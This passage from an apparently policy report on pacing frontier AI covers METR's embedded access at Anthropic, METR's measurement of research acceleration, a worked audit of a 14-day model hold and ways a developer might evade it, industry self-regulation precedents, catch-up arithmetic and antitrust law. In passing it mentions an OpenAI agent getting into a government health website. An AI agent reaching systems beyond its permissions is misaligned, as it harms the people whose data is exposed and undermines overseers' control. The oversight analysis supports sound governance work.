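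Release dates lag behind a company's internal progress. The evaluator METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models that had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Public releases alone could not have shown when Anthropic's researchers got these models.

Public test scores can reveal a change in pace over a longer period. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by models that reason step by step. This is useful evidence about the industry, but it would not show a two-week hold at one company.

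Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate Anthropic's pace from the company's published figure that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Some of his METR colleagues disagree, and the result assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be, which an outsider can't check.

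### Evaluators inside the company

In September, Amodei proposed giving embedded evaluators employee-like access to each company. They would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training processes as well as finished models. He considers this access the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable.

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that METR had begun to receive this access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees got company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that customer data, legally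 privileged information and details of model architecture are off limits.

METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of Anthropic's three-tier system. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but can publish without permission. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

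Mowshowitz praises the commitment but thinks companies have not delivered the full access they promised, because they have intellectual property to protect. The exception for architecture could matter for pacing, because an evaluator who cannot see a model's design may struggle to tell whether a supposedly minor training run is the start of the next model.

Amodei and Anthropic both cite bank supervision as a precedent. Regulators keep resident examiners inside the largest banks to find risks before they harm the public. Unlike METR, which is at Anthropic by invitation, these examiners represent an authority that can demand records and order a bank to change its practices. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, objects that large banks get whole teams of examiners with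 rotating staff. He argues that six people who also have to design their own tests will leave a good deal unread, and that Anthropic should add evaluators as its models become more capable.

METR has one advantage over bank examiners, whose findings are normally confidential, because it can publish what it learns. According to WPXI, Amodei called in his November essay for a law requiring embedded evaluators. Under such a law, a developer could no longer send them away.

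### METR's November study

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside measurement of a developer's pace so far. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the assessment began before the embedded evaluator programme and is separate from it, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

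The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked from 12 August to 29 October on a study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw test scores for unreleased models and figures on training compute, efficiency, headcount, code and spending on AI agents. They also read staff surveys, interviewed about 15 people and met frequently with two Anthropic specialists in measuring research speed. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive, according to METR's account in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

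Most METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The estimate depends a good deal on which models and methods go into it.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
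|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's earlier published figure, without its newest internal models | 1.7 times |

METR gives two possible reasons for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its growth since then, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests.

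METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, but is very uncertain, and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, then by this guess Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. AI mostly assisted researchers and did little research entirely on its own, although METR saw signs that this could soon change.

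Staff gave much higher estimates. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR had already criticised Anthropic's use of such evidence in May, when it found that an earlier staff survey, which had a small sample and framing problems, provided little evidence about the overall level of risk (METR, 2026).

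The study has other limits. The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, so Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, doubts how well the findings apply to more complex work. Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. But METR may have underestimated the acceleration if automating more research tasks is already adding to it. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of bottlenecks changed several times during the project.

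The public has to take much of this on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR said so at the top of its report. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but he says that publishing the exact causes of the speedup would show other companies how to go faster. That is a good reason to keep the details from rivals, since the study is meant to support pacing, but a much weaker reason to keep them from a government institute that could read the full report in confidence and say whether it agrees.

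METR's access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI was not yet speeding up its research "by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two but called a higher figure plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. It said the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to an Associated Press story carried by KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

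Even this much access would not show whether Anthropic had kept to a short hold, so an auditor has to examine the hold itself. If each new model makes research 1.2 times as fast, six 14-day holds in a year would set research back by only 14 days in total and lower a measured pace of 1.9 to about 1.83. METR's confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, which is too wide to distinguish six perfect holds from none.

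### How independent the evaluators are

METR's *Featured Research* page states that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens (free use of their models). The Associated Press reports that donations pay for METR's work. Bot Mutiny reports that METR mostly used Anthropic's tokens to analyse data for the November study. This arrangement fits Anthropic's rule that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

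Critics worry more about access and publication. CNA reports concerns among researchers that AI companies could influence reviews by restricting what evaluators publish or see. METR has worked at Anthropic under at least three sets of terms:

| Work | What METR could see | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Review of a risk report on misalignment, published 20 October | The internal risk report | Could veto publication or redact anything |
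| Study of research speed, published 5 November | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | Could redact any non-public information |
| Embedded evaluation, announced 15 October | Nearly what a risk employee sees | No veto; redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance |

According to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), Anthropic made no redactions under the strictest terms. It redacted heavily in the November study, where METR had seen far more. The embedded team's terms are better because METR may also state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

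METR also advises developers on their safety policies, so it may end up judging a policy it helped to shape. Any evaluator that wants to be invited back also has some reason to soften its criticism. METR's record is reassuring. It told Anthropic in May that a risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and contradicted the company's public account again in November. But a standard also has to work when the evaluator is less willing to contradict the company.

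Donations may also be too small to pay for evaluators across the whole industry. Six evaluators at each of the six companies in the White House accord would be 36 people, and Krell thinks six is far too few for one company. The levy suggested earlier for the industry authority could pay for more evaluators. If the authority then assigned them to companies, a developer could not choose the most agreeable ones.

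### An audit of a 14-day hold

Suppose a developer finishes training a model called Cedar on 1 March. It is not allowed to use Cedar for capability research until 15 March, but 12 safety projects are exempt. Before the hold begins, the developer gives an auditor a list of these projects and a hash of Cedar's weights.

The auditor first checks the starting date against the training logs. During training, a developer saves copies of the unfinished model, and one saved in late February may be nearly as good as the final version. The 14 days in Anthropic's rule start only after training ends, so researchers could use such a copy early without technically breaking the rule. The auditor should therefore also check whether anyone used a late copy.

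The auditor will check access permissions next. The exempt projects employ 90 people, but 130 accounts can run Cedar. Of the other 40 accounts, 25 belong to staff who maintain the servers and 15 to capability researchers whose access nobody removed. The auditor will read the logs of those 15 accounts closely, although having access is not a breach. Automated agents need the same check, since an agent working for a capability team could call Cedar without any person asking it to.

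The auditor then compares two sets of computing records. The system that assigns jobs to chips shows 400,000 chip-hours spent running Cedar, while the projects' records account for only 388,000. The unexplained 3 per cent could be crashed jobs or unreported research. Because the developer produced both sets, the auditor should also ask the cloud provider for the bill if the developer rents its computers. The bill won't identify the model, but it makes it harder to hide a job by deleting it from both sets.

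The exempt projects ran 2,000 jobs, and the auditor reads 150 chosen at random. If 40 were really capability research, the sample has about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one. If only four were, the chance falls to 27 per cent. Four large jobs can matter more than 40 small ones, so the auditor reads all the largest jobs too.

The auditor interviews staff to find out about work that Cedar's logs don't record. For example, a researcher might see a useful idea in Cedar's output during a safety project and try it out with an older model. The auditor chooses whom to interview, keeps managers out of the room, and asks what people learned from Cedar and where they used it. If two members of a team give different answers, the auditor goes back to the records.

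The auditor's final report should state how much the auditor could check. "We traced 97 per cent of the company's computing and found no capability research in our sample" is more useful to a rival than "the company complied".

### When safety work improves capability

Some of Cedar's jobs will be hard to classify even with complete records.

| Work during the hold | How it helps safety | How it helps capability |
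|---|---|---|
| Repairing the programs that score training tasks | The next model has fewer chances to learn to cheat | The next model learns more from each task |
| Writing difficult tests of independent work | Testers can find dangerous abilities | Trainers can reuse the tests as lessons |
| Making a monitor cheaper to run | The company can watch every agent | The same method makes research agents cheaper |

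In the first case, Cedar finds and repairs flaws in 300 scoring programs that the developer will use to train its next model. A strict auditor might report a breach because the repairs will make that model more capable. The safety team would then delay such repairs until after the next hold, or give them to an older model that misses some of the flaws. A lenient auditor might accept the project because its title mentions cheating. The developer could then move some of its most valuable capability research into projects with similar titles.

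Some false alarms are inevitable. An auditor who wrongly flags 5 per cent of legitimate jobs will flag seven or eight in a sample of 150, even if the developer has followed the rule. A second reviewer should look at each flagged job before anyone calls it a breach.

Judging these jobs by where their results are used would help. The safety team could repair the scoring programs at once, but the developer could not use the repaired versions in capability training until 15 March. Software teams already record when each change enters their code, so an auditor could check this without judging anyone's intentions. An honest team would lose at most two weeks. Even if all the repairs went into training on the first day after the hold, the rule would have served its purpose of delaying the gain in capability.

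### Who may audit

California's AB 1405 concerns a register of AI auditors, and Illinois's SB 315 concerns audits from 2028. A register can help a developer or regulator find auditors, but being listed does not show that a firm can read training logs. Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. A state could require evidence of the first two for registration. Access and freedom to publish depend on the developer unless a law or contract guarantees them.

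Tests of an auditor's independence also need to be broader than METR's case suggests. Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator, and a large consultancy can earn more from its other work for AI companies than from evaluating them. Auditors should have to disclose their income from such work, and a standard could bar them from auditing a system they helped to build.

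The Illinois date is late for pacing AI development, because time horizons will grow roughly ninefold between December 2026 and January 2028 if they keep doubling every four months. The planned industry authority reportedly intends to certify auditors and could start sooner. It could test candidates on the records of an invented hold that contain several hidden breaches, and certify those who find most of them without accusing too many honest teams.

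## Making companies comply

If an auditor finds that a developer used Cedar too early, the finding changes little unless somebody can punish the developer. Private bodies have tried to discipline their own members in several American industries. The bodies for brokers, nuclear power stations and chemical plants had very different powers and different results.

### Brokers

FINRA, the model for the planned AI authority, gets its power from federal law. A registered broker or dealer must join a national securities association unless it trades only on an exchange it belongs to, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2023). In practice that association is FINRA, so a firm FINRA expels generally cannot keep dealing with the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the public regulator, must approve most changes to FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

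FINRA expelled 19 firms and imposed 1,102 bars on individuals between 2020 and 2024, according to its *Key Statistics*. When it expelled a firm called Reid & Rudiger, it also barred the cofounders, as its *News Releases & Statements* records. Without such bars, the owners of an expelled firm could open another. A private AI body could not copy the bar on individuals on its own, because developers would remain free to employ anyone it had barred.

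Fines matter less. FINRA imposed 74.2 million dollars in fines in 2025, according to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. An AI developer with revenue of 50 billion dollars a year takes in that much in about 13 hours. An AI authority would need much larger fines or a credible threat of expulsion. It should still treat fines the way FINRA does. FINRA budgets for no income from fines and does not tie staff pay to them, so its examiners have no financial reason to look for offences.

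The number of cases such a body brings is a poor guide to how strict it is. According to a law firm's count reported by ThinkAdvisor (2026), FINRA's disciplinary actions fell by 22 per cent in 2025, to 431, while fines, restitution and surrendered profits rose by 77 per cent, to a total of $154 million.

FINRA's history also shows the risk of open-ended exemptions. Decades ago the SEC excused some exchange members from joining, because they typically worked on a trading floor and did little business elsewhere. By 2023 the SEC was concerned that FINRA had no direct authority over the exempt firms, which did not have to report their US government bond trades to it. The SEC then narrowed the exemption. A pacing law that exempts small developers or safety research should set an expiry date for the exemption, so that legislators have to review it.

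### Nuclear power stations

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Every company that operates a US nuclear plant has belonged to it since, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007).

INPO regularly sends a team of about 20 people to each plant, including its own inspectors and people who work for rival utilities. The team gives the plant a grade, which the public does not see. According to the Oil & Gas Journal, the chief executives of all the utilities see one another's grades at a conference.

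If a utility ignores a problem, INPO's chief executive raises it with the utility's chief executive, then with its board. The last step is to suspend the utility's membership. INPO wrote in 2007 that it had never needed to do this, but that a suspended utility would have trouble getting insurance. The utilities' collective insurer, NEIL, reads INPO's evaluations for anything that affects whether NEIL can cover a plant.

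INPO has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has the legal power to close a plant. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a member, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown after its own inspection. A utility therefore knows that a bad grade from INPO could lead the NRC to shut down its plant.

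INPO reported that in the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63 per cent of its possible output and shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91 per cent, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns. But INPO was judging its own success, and it had no plants outside the scheme for comparison. It also failed to prevent a serious lapse at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that corrosion had eaten deep into the reactor's lid. INPO attributed this partly to a weak safety culture, a problem it was responsible for detecting.

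The US national commission that investigated the 2010 BP Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered whether the oil industry should copy INPO. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* summarises the commission's reasons for thinking it should: an accident at the worst company damages all the others, companies cannot operate without government permission, and the industry knows more about its equipment than a regulator ever could. The first and third reasons apply to frontier AI, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, but AI developers mostly do not need government permission to operate.

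The commission also described a body to avoid, the American Petroleum Institute, which wrote safety standards for drilling while serving as the industry's main lobbyist. Industry officials told the commission that the institute's standards were increasingly set at the "lowest common denominator", a level almost every operator could already meet. The government adopted many of these standards as regulations, so the regulations had the same weaknesses. INPO, by contrast, stays out of legislative and media campaigns for nuclear power. The AI authority should adopt the same rule, even though its founders will keep lobbying for themselves.

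INPO's use of borrowed staff would be hard to copy in AI. In 2006 utilities lent it more than 600 employees for short assignments, mostly to inspect other utilities' plants. Nuclear companies could share operating secrets fairly safely because regulation limited competition between them, but OpenAI is unlikely to let Google's engineers read its training logs. An AI authority would therefore need its own staff. INPO's size suggests how many. In 2007 it had about 360 people for 27 members, or around 13 per company, which is about twice the size of METR's team at Anthropic.

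### Chemical plants

In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association started Responsible Care, which required its members to adopt more than 100 management practices covering pollution, accidents and relations with neighbours. Five years earlier, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent over the 1980s.

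Companies did not have to reach any particular result. One code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste, but each company chose how much to reduce it and assessed its own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

King and Lenox, two business-school researchers, published the best-known test of the programme in 2000. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the reports of toxic releases that plants must file with the federal government. They weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous each was, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and type of product, and measured how far actual emissions were above or below the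 prediction.

Companies in Responsible Care were dirtier than comparable outsiders when the programme began, and they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, members still improved more slowly, but the gap was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully. The researchers were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, but they were more confident that it did not make members improve faster. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half during the period, so a trade association could have pointed to real progress that it had not caused.

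In 2002 the programme's leaders announced a new management system and a security programme that third parties would verify, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that his more recent research suggested these reforms had helped.

Studies with more years of data are less encouraging. Certification by an outside auditor became compulsory for members in 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied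 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members' greenhouse gas emissions per unit of output have fallen by 14 per cent since 2017, but it gives no figure for non-members. King and Lenox's study shows why that comparison is essential.

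A likely reason for the disappointing results is that an auditor can certify a management system without asking how much the plant emits. Certification could fail in the same way for pacing, since an auditor could approve a developer's procedure for holding models even if no model ever triggered a hold. A certificate should therefore also state how many models the developer held, for how long, and what it found before ending each hold.

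### What the AI authority has and what it lacks

| Source of power | FINRA | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Planned AI authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure to belong | Federal law | All operators belong, and leaving would threaten their insurance | Membership of the trade association | Reputation |
| Public regulator behind it | The SEC | The NRC | None that enforced the codes | None |
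| Worst penalty | Loss of the right to trade | Suspension, with trouble getting insurance | Expulsion, never used | None announced |
| Who inspects | FINRA's examiners | INPO staff and other utilities' employees | The company itself | Auditors certified by the authority |

Under the plan, the authority would have better inspection than Responsible Care had in its first decade, but no stronger penalty. Stan mentions that Nick Clegg, a former senior Meta executive, was among those who criticized self-policing in the days around the announcement. The chemical industry's record supports the critics, but INPO shows that not every private body fails.

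The founders could agree by contract that each will place a deposit with a bank and lose it if an independent panel finds a breach. Suppose a developer could gain 500 million dollars by using a model during a hold, and the auditor has a 60 per cent chance of catching it. Cheating would then lose money on average only if the deposit were more than 500 million dollars divided by 0.6, or about 830 million dollars. The contract would also need a long notice period for resignations, so that a member could not leave on the day its model reached a trigger. American courts sometimes refuse to enforce a sum that punishes a breach instead of estimating the loss from it, so the founders would have to draft the contract carefully.

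Shared ratings would cost less. The chief executives of nuclear utilities compare their INPO grades privately, and the heads of six AI companies could compare their monitoring scores the same way. The effect would depend on how much a company wants its rivals' respect, so it would be weakest on one that is proud of ignoring them.

Only a government can make a company join, demand records from one that has not joined, or order it to stop. Deposits and grades affect only companies that have already agreed to them.

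### Turning a voluntary standard into a duty

Australia has gone furthest towards supplying those powers. Its government dropped plans for ten mandatory "guardrails" on AI in December 2025 (Johnson, 2025, *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*), but in July 2026 it announced a set of Australian Standards for AI (Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, *AI in Australia's interests*). A new Office of AI in the prime minister's department was to draft the standards, and a bill was expected in early 2027 (Information Age, *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*). David Shoebridge, a Greens senator, complained to SBS that the office would have no statutory powers.

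The safety duties announced on 10 November answer part of that complaint, because a separate regulator would enforce them with "significant penalties". Piper Alderman links the announcement to an incident in which an OpenAI agent got into a government health website that included a portal for Medicare statistics. Also on 10 November, the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. One was to consider compulsory reporting of AI misbehaviour within a fixed time. Another was to explore limits on how the authorities can use a company's reports against it. Such limits could help pacing, because a hold triggered by an incident will not begin if the developer is afraid to report the incident.

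Australia's power over frontier developers comes from access to its market, since they train their models elsewhere. The duties, which include security controls during development, would apply to any frontier developer that wants to operate there. But a developer can leave instead of complying. Suppose Australia brings in 2 per cent of a developer's revenue, and holding back a new model costs it 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue for as long as the hold lasts. A 73-day hold would then cost as much as losing its Australian customers for a year. If countries with 20 per cent of its sales adopted the same rule, the hold would have to last two years before leaving made sense. Stan reports that 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI in September, so such a group is conceivable, although calling for oversight does not commit a country to closing its market.

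In the United States, breaking the voluntary White House Accord of 29 September 2026 carries no penalty of its own, but a public promise can become legally enforceable in other ways. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives its customers, and has often done so when companies broke their own privacy policies. If the six signatories publish the minimum internal standards they have promised for January, one that then breaks its own standards could face the same kind of case. If they keep the standards private, there will be little to compare their conduct with. Nvidia, which signed the accord, could refuse to supply chips to a developer that skipped a hold, but a promise about its own internal controls would not oblige it to.

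As State Senator Jerry McNerney proposed it in spring 2025, California's SB 813 would instead reward AI developers for being certified by private organisations that the state designates. A certified developer would gain a defence if sued over an injury or property damage. The legislature has since amended the bill, so the final text may not include that defence.

The reward could attract the wrong companies. King and Lenox expected dirtier chemical companies to join Responsible Care, partly because membership would help them argue in court that they had not been negligent, and dirtier companies did join more often. A law like SB 813 could reduce this danger by protecting a developer only for conduct the auditor had examined, and ending that protection as soon as the developer skipped a hold.

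On 3 September, five state legislators who sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California called on developers to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They said the framework should not replace government action. If the developers produced one, these legislators would be well placed to propose a law requiring every developer in their states to follow it.

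A government that buys only from developers that observe holds could also require them to certify that they have done so. This would add a penalty for lying, because under the US False Claims Act a company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss. The government would have to accept that it might sometimes go without the best model, which defence agencies in particular would be reluctant to do.

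Insurance could give developers a reason to watch one another. Suppose six developers form a mutual insurer, as the nuclear utilities did, and share losses equally. One skips a hold, which raises the yearly chance of a $3 billion loss from 1 to 3 per cent. The extra expected cost is $60 million a year, of which the offender pays $10 million and the other five pay $50 million. Those five would want to see its test results and could refuse to cover it.

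But nuclear operators have to carry insurance to keep their licences. A rich AI company can go without it unless a law, a lender or a large customer requires it. The pool would also be far too small to cover a true catastrophe, which is the same problem that limits liability.

### Companies and countries outside the standard

Which companies stay out of a voluntary scheme depends on how much they must do as members. Responsible Care required little, and poor performers joined for the protection. A pacing standard that made members pause development or release would require a lot, so the developers most determined to race would probably stay out. They could then sell to the members' customers while the members waited.

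Congress could close this gap for companies in the United States, as it did for brokers. Abroad, the closest precedent may be the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Narayanan and colleagues describe how it publishes lists of countries that fall short, which gives governments a reason to improve. Banks are more suspicious of customers from a listed country, so being listed costs the country money. In 2023, Narayanan and colleagues recommended that the United States begin discussions in the G7 about an equivalent for AI.

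An AI version might list countries whose developers ignore agreed holds, and chip exporters and cloud companies could then demand extra checks from buyers there. This could work on a small country that wants to host data centres. A listing would add little pressure on China, which is a large market with its own chipmakers and cloud providers and already faces American export controls.

A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but once it publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, nobody can recall every copy, and users can remove the safeguards. Any hold on these open-weight models therefore has to come before publication. Cloud providers could still refuse to host a model that had skipped its tests. Because the largest models need expensive hardware, a refusal would keep them from many casual users, but not from a government or a well-funded criminal group.

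### How long before an outsider catches up

Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead, meaning that it would take an outsider *L* months at the leader's normal pace to reach the leader's present position. While the leader slows down, it makes *q* months of normal progress each month, and the outsider makes *r*. If *r* is greater than *q*, the outsider catches up after

*T* = *L* / (*r* − *q*)

months. Amodei's estimates supply values for *L*: a few months between leading American developers, taken here as three, and usually no more than six to 12 months between American and Chinese models.

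| What happens | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader stops, outsider moves at the leader's normal pace | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Leader moves at half pace, outsider at the normal pace | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Leader at half pace, outsider at four-fifths | 10 months | 20 months | 40 months |
| Leader at half pace, outsider a quarter faster than normal | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |

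With the same 12-month lead, the answer ranges from one year to more than three, depending on the outsider's pace. That pace matters as much as the size of the lead, but estimates of the lead usually don't include it.

The size of the US lead depends on which models people compare. If an American company's best internal model is three months ahead of its best released one, and a Chinese rival releases each model as soon as it is ready, a six-month gap between their public models means a nine-month gap between their best models. If the Chinese company is also holding back a better model, the gap is less than nine months. Mowshowitz thinks the US lead is larger than Amodei says. He and someone who looks only at public test scores could both be reasoning correctly from different evidence.

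The size of the gap also depends on whether it is measured backward or forward in time. Suppose a leader is ten points ahead on some test and now gains 20 points a year, up from ten, while the outsider still gains ten. The leader had the outsider's present score six months ago, so the gap appears to be six months, but the outsider will need a year to reach the leader's present score. METR found that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace, so the example is plausible.

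Tests can also make the outsider look closer than it is, because a developer can tune a model to do well on popular tests without making it equally good at unfamiliar work. The average gap may be small even when the gap in a particular skill is large, or the reverse, so if a hold exists because of cyberattacks, the relevant lead is the one in cyberattack skills.

An agency deciding on a hold should therefore use a range. With a lead of six to 12 months over China, a 60-day hold is safe on any of these assumptions. The risk comes from repeating the hold or setting a release condition that nobody knows how to meet.

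### Does pacing hand over the lead?

Critics such as Sacks argue that a hold shrinks the American lead if it does not bind China, and that a country with much better AI could gain a large military and economic advantage. If AI soon does most AI research, a lead of even a few months at that point could become permanent. On this view, the period just before then is the worst time to slow down.

This is a serious argument against an open-ended pause by one country. It is weaker against short holds, because supporters of pacing have several good replies.

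A developer can lose its lead in a day if someone steals its model's weights. Suppose a developer is nine months ahead, with a 30 per cent chance that someone steals its best model and reduces the lead to zero. Its expected lead is 6.3 months. A security hold that shortens the lead by one month but cuts the chance of theft to 10 per cent raises the expected lead to 7.2 months (eight months times 0.9). A one-month hold increases the expected lead if it brings the chance of theft below about 21 per cent. A hold used for something other than security would not have this benefit.

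Followers may also depend on the leader. They can train on the answers of its released models, read its papers and avoid its mistakes. If they rely on it heavily, they will slow down when it does, and *r* in the formula will fall. Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much they rely on American work, so it would be risky to base a long hold on the assumption that they would slow down too.

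Another reply is that winning means little if the winner can't control what it has built. Critics can answer that an uncontrolled Chinese system would be just as dangerous and might come from less careful people. Both points are reasonable, and together they favour using the lead for safety work while it exists, since a country that finishes nine months ahead could have used those months for that work.

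A standard could include an escape clause that shortens holds when an outsider is within, say, three months of catching up. This answers the critics, but it would relax the rule when competition was most intense. Developers would also have an incentive to exaggerate their rivals' progress, so an agency with access to intelligence should estimate that progress, using a method it has published in advance.

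The American and Chinese governments have begun talks on AI, which offer the only real way to remove the problem. Sharing reports of serious incidents would be the easier first step and could later give both countries a common trigger. Equal holds would be harder to agree on because, as with companies, they preserve the leader's head start. China would have reason to ask for something in return, most obviously more advanced chips, which would shorten the lead that American negotiators want to protect.

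## Keeping the agreement within competition law

Two governments can agree to slow their AI industries without breaking competition law, but two companies that made the same agreement might break it. Competition law is based on the premise that customers gain when rivals race to offer them something better, while a pacing standard is based on the premise that, for some AI models, racing is itself dangerous.

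### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Agreements between rivals to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output are normally illegal "per se", or automatically. The plaintiff only has to prove that the rivals made the agreement, and the court does not consider its benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff first shows that the agreement harms competition, and the companies may answer that it has benefits. The plaintiff can then argue that a milder restriction would have produced the same benefits.

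Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could treat a formal agreement to pause as a limit on output, because it keeps products back, and condemn it per se. The wording could matter a good deal. The law firm Holland & Knight expects a court to see a joint promise to slow capability very differently from a joint promise to fund safety research while each company sets its own timetable.

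Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a company that decides on its own to wait 14 days runs little risk under it. But waiting alone doesn't solve the competitive problem. Felstead points out that the features that would make a joint pause work, such as firm commitments, notices to rivals, verification and penalties, are also good evidence of an agreement.

Losing such a case is expensive. Suppose 20 million subscribers each pay 20 dollars a month for a chatbot, and a court finds that an illegal slowdown made the service worth 5 per cent less for six months. Each subscriber has lost 6 dollars, for a total of 120 million dollars. American law triples this to 360 million. The plaintiffs can collect all of it from any one of the companies, and that company has no right to make the others pay their share. The Justice Department can also bring criminal charges against the worst cartels, with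 prison terms of up to ten years.

Article 101 of the European Union's main treaty prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, including those that limit or control "technical development". That phrase fits pacing even more closely than the American idea of output does. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, even if it is an American developer, as long as the agreement affects customers in Europe.

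### Carmakers that agreed to wait

In the closest American precedent, a case about delay, the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association in January 1969. It accused them of conspiring since 1953 to avoid competing over devices that reduce pollution from cars. The companies had agreed to share their patents on these devices without royalties and, according to the department, to install the devices only on dates they had all accepted.

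One example was a system that returns crankcase fumes to the engine. The department alleged that the carmakers could have fitted it nationwide on 1962 models, and that some were willing to, but that they agreed to wait until 1963. It also accused them of trying to delay exhaust controls until the 1967 models. In 1964 California approved four devices from other manufacturers, which allowed the state to require exhaust controls on 1966 models. The carmakers then announced that they could meet the earlier date.

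The companies settled the case before trial in the autumn of 1969, without admitting wrongdoing or paying a fine. The settlement forbade them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and required them to license their existing patents without royalties.

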